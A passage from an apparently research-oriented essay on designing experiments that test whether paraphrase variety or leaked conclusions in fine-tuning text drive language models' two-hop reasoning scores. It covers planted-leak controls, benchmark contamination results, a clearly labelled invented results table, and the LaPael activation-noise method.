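Each set should have the same number of documents and tokens for each fact, and each model should train for the same number of steps. Berglund and colleagues kept only the number of documents fixed in their chatbot study, and so did Park and colleagues when they compared kinds of training text. But documents can vary greatly in length. One of Park and colleagues' sample paraphrases, about a virus that makes raw chicken safe to eat, has 21 words. A sample paragraph on the implications of the same news, written by the same model, has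 more than 350. The implications may have worked better partly because they contained much more text.

The experimenter also has to decide when to stop training. Park and colleagues tested each run at 11 points and reported the best score, though they found using the final point didn't change the overall pattern for the generated texts. Picking the best score favours whichever training set has the most variable results. It would be safer to choose the stopping point and learning rate for each set using recall questions, and look at two-hop scores only afterwards.

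The recall questions should use wordings that don't appear in the training text. Lampinen and colleagues included such questions, rewording trained facts without reversing them, to check that the model had learned the material. Adding inferences to the training text also improved accuracy on these questions, so better recall may account for some of the gains on reversals and syllogisms.

Two-hop scores depend heavily on recall. If a model recalls each of two facts independently with probability *r*, it recalls both with probability *r*², which is 25% when *r* is 50% and about 90% when *r* is 95%. Strict paraphrases could therefore raise the two-hop score a great deal just by making each fact easier to recall. This would still be a benefit of varied wording, but it wouldn't mean that the model had become better at combining facts.

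Training can also harm a model's general ability to reason. O'Neill and colleagues checked for this by putting facts the model had not been trained on in the prompt and asking questions that required using them. Strict accuracy fell from 83.3% to 73.9% after training on twenty facts with varied examples. Running the same check on all four models would show whether a low two-hop score came from this kind of damage.

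### Planting leaks

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports the closest published experiment with planted leaks, though it uses benchmark problems instead of invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the same data, but with 500 examples replaced by rewritten problems from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. The rewrites changed the text but kept the logic. Half of the benchmark's 250 problems had four rewrites each in the training data, and the other half had none.

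The table shows how much higher these models scored after ten epochs than models trained on the ordinary examples alone.

| Model | Problems with planted versions | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.9 points | +11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.2 points | +9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.3 points | +11.4 points |

Most of the gain also appeared on problems with no planted versions, presumably because the models had practised on similar ones. If the researchers had compared only the two halves of the benchmark within the second version of each model, they would have estimated the effect of the leaks at about 3–6 points instead of 13–17. Some of Olmo's gain on problems without planted versions came from a decline in the comparison model, whose accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth epochs.

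A researcher testing models on invented facts could plant leaks for a random half of the fact pairs and also train a second model with no leaks. Comparing the two halves in the first model would show how a leak affects answers to its own question. Comparing the first model's leak-free half with the same pairs in the second model would show whether leaks about some facts help with others.

Planted sentences could help just by adding another mention of Orla Venn. To check for this, the experimenter can train another model with "Orla Venn works in an office" in place of "Orla Venn works in Brask". The MuSR researchers ran a similar control in a separate experiment, training Olmo on the existing documents most similar to MuSR problems. Accuracy stayed near 66%, but rose to 86–88% when Olmo was trained on exact or altered copies of the problems. This control was fairly weak because the documents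 they searched contained nothing much like a MuSR problem. The sentence about Venn's office is a much closer match for the leak it replaces.

Varying the number of planted leaks also helps the experimenter judge whether leaks missed by an audit could explain the result. For example, the experimenter could replace 1, 3, 10 or 30 of the 300 paraphrases for each pair of facts with leaks. Suppose the audit misses at most three leaks per pair, and three planted leaks raise the two-hop score by one point. Similar leaks can't then explain a score 30 points above chance. This reasoning fails if the real leaks raise the score more than the planted ones do, so the planted ones should vary in wording and include merged sentences as well as stated conclusions.

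### Removing flagged documents

If an experimenter already has a large set of unrestricted paraphrases, they can remove the documents that the audit flagged and train again. But removing documents also leaves less text about the facts, which could lower the score by itself. To allow for this, another model should train on the set after the random removal of an equal number of unflagged documents. The estimated effect of the flagged documents is then

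accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removing flagged documents.

The random removals should be distributed across facts in the same way as the flagged paraphrases. If the audit flagged 60 of the 300 paraphrases about Venn and her observatory and none about another director, all 60 random removals should also come from the text about Venn. They should also be similar in length to the flagged paraphrases. Any leaks the audit missed remain in both sets, so the estimate covers only the leaks it found.

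Flagged documents may also have the most unusual wording, because asking for more variety encourages additions. Removing them would then reduce variety as well as leaks. Editing the answer out of these documents instead keeps most of their wording. For example, "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory in Brask" can become "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory in a small town". If editing the documents lowers the score as much as removing them, the loss of variety can't be the main reason for the drop.

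An experimenter who can't train again can separately score the questions whose answers leaked, as Shi did. However, those questions may be easier or harder than the others.

### Four invented sets of results

The scores in this table are invented. They show two-hop accuracy without a chain of thought, and each column is a different possible outcome of the experiment. In every outcome, each model recalls about 95% of the separate facts in new wordings.

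| Training text | Wording helps | Leaks help | Both help | Cause unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Strict paraphrases | 40% | 6% | 22% | 6% |
| Strict paraphrases with planted leaks | 52% | 41% | 43% | 7% |
| Unrestricted paraphrases | 41% | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| Unrestricted, flagged documents removed | 40% | 7% | 23% | 38% |
| Unrestricted, random documents removed | 41% | 39% | 41% | 39% |

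In the "wording helps" column, strict paraphrases do as well as unrestricted ones, and removing flagged documents makes almost no difference. Planted leaks still raise the score to 52%, so leaks could have affected the result, but the unrestricted paraphrases apparently contained too few of them.

The unrestricted score is almost the same in the "leaks help" column, but for a different reason. Strict paraphrases score only one point higher than repetition. Planting leaks among them raises their score to the unrestricted level, and removing the flagged documents from the unrestricted set lowers its score to 7%. An experimenter who had trained only on repetition and unrestricted paraphrases would have seen the score rise from 5% to 40% and might have credited the varied wording.

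If varied wording and added content both help, strict paraphrases account for 17 of the 37 points gained over repetition. The other 20 points almost disappear when the experimenter removes the flagged documents.

The last column is the hardest to interpret, because unrestricted paraphrases help but strict paraphrases, planted leaks and the flagged documents all make little difference. The audit may have missed a kind of leak that nobody thought to plant. The unrestricted text may also contain something useful that isn't a leak, such as practice at answering questions. The next step would be to read more of the unflagged documents and then add one kind of content at a time to the strict paraphrases.

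Small differences in a real table could be noise. With 100 two-hop questions, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 40% is about 10 points either way, and with 1,000 questions it is about 3. The experimenter should also repeat each run with new random seeds and, if possible, new sets of paraphrases, because one set with an unusual amount of added content could affect many questions.

### Varying the activations instead of the text

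An experimenter may be able to add variety without writing any paraphrases of the tested facts. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Paraphrasing*, describe a method called LaPael that leaves the text alone and adds noise to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They insert small networks into five early layers of the model. If *h* is one of these numbers, a network changes it to

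*h*′ = *h* × (1 − *m* + *mz*),

where *z* is random noise that depends on the text and *m*, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the noise gets through. Training pushes *m* towards zero for names, so that the noise doesn't blur what a sentence is about.

The networks learn what noise to add by training on paraphrases of other facts. GPT-3.5 writes ten paraphrases of each training sentence, changing the words before the answer but keeping the answer at the end. Kang and colleagues train the networks so that the original sentence with noise produces roughly the same range of activations as the paraphrases do without it. They then fine-tune the model on new facts with the noise switched on.

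They tested the method on three sets of questions, with one training sentence per question, such as "The Super Bowl 50 MVP was Von Miller." The table shows how often Vicuna-7B gave exactly the right answer.

| Training | SQuAD | StreamingQA | ArchivalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 66.3% | 82.1% | 62.6% |
| One sentence plus paraphrases | 68.5% | 85.5% | 64.9% |
| One sentence with learned noise | 72.5% | 84.5% | 68.4% |

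The model did better with the noise than with written paraphrases on two of the three sets. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the paraphrases of other facts first and then on the new sentences without noise. It did far worse this way than with the noise on all three sets, so the benefit wasn't simply due to extra training on those paraphrases.

In principle, LaPael could supply variety without leaks. The model is always trained to predict the words of the original sentence, so "Brask" never comes after Orla Venn's name unless the experimenter put it there. LaPael's networks were trained only on paraphrases of other facts, so they have no information about Brask to pass on. Kang and colleagues list as a limitation that LaPael can't fix the reversal curse, because the text still lacks the reversed sentence, but this would be an advantage in a reversal test.

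That protection depends on how the experimenter trains the networks. If the networks learned from paraphrases of the tested facts, a merged sentence about Venn and Brask could influence the noise, and searching the fine-tuning text would not find that sentence.

It is less clear whether noise can provide the same kinds of variety as paraphrases. In one test on StreamingQA, random noise gave 83.5% accuracy and noise that the networks had learned from paraphrases gave 84.1%, so much of the benefit may come from reducing overfitting. The method also can't reorder the facts in a document, and reordering helped more than rewording in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Because the method leaves most names unchanged, "Tolm", Venn's home town, would probably remain a reliable cue for the observatory in a profile that always mentions the town first.

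These tests only asked about facts stated in the training text, so they didn't measure inference. Adding LaPael to the comparison of the four training sets would address this. The model would train on the same repeated sentences as in the first set, but with noise added by networks trained on other facts. If it scored higher on two-hop questions than with repetition alone, added content about Venn or Brask couldn't be the reason.
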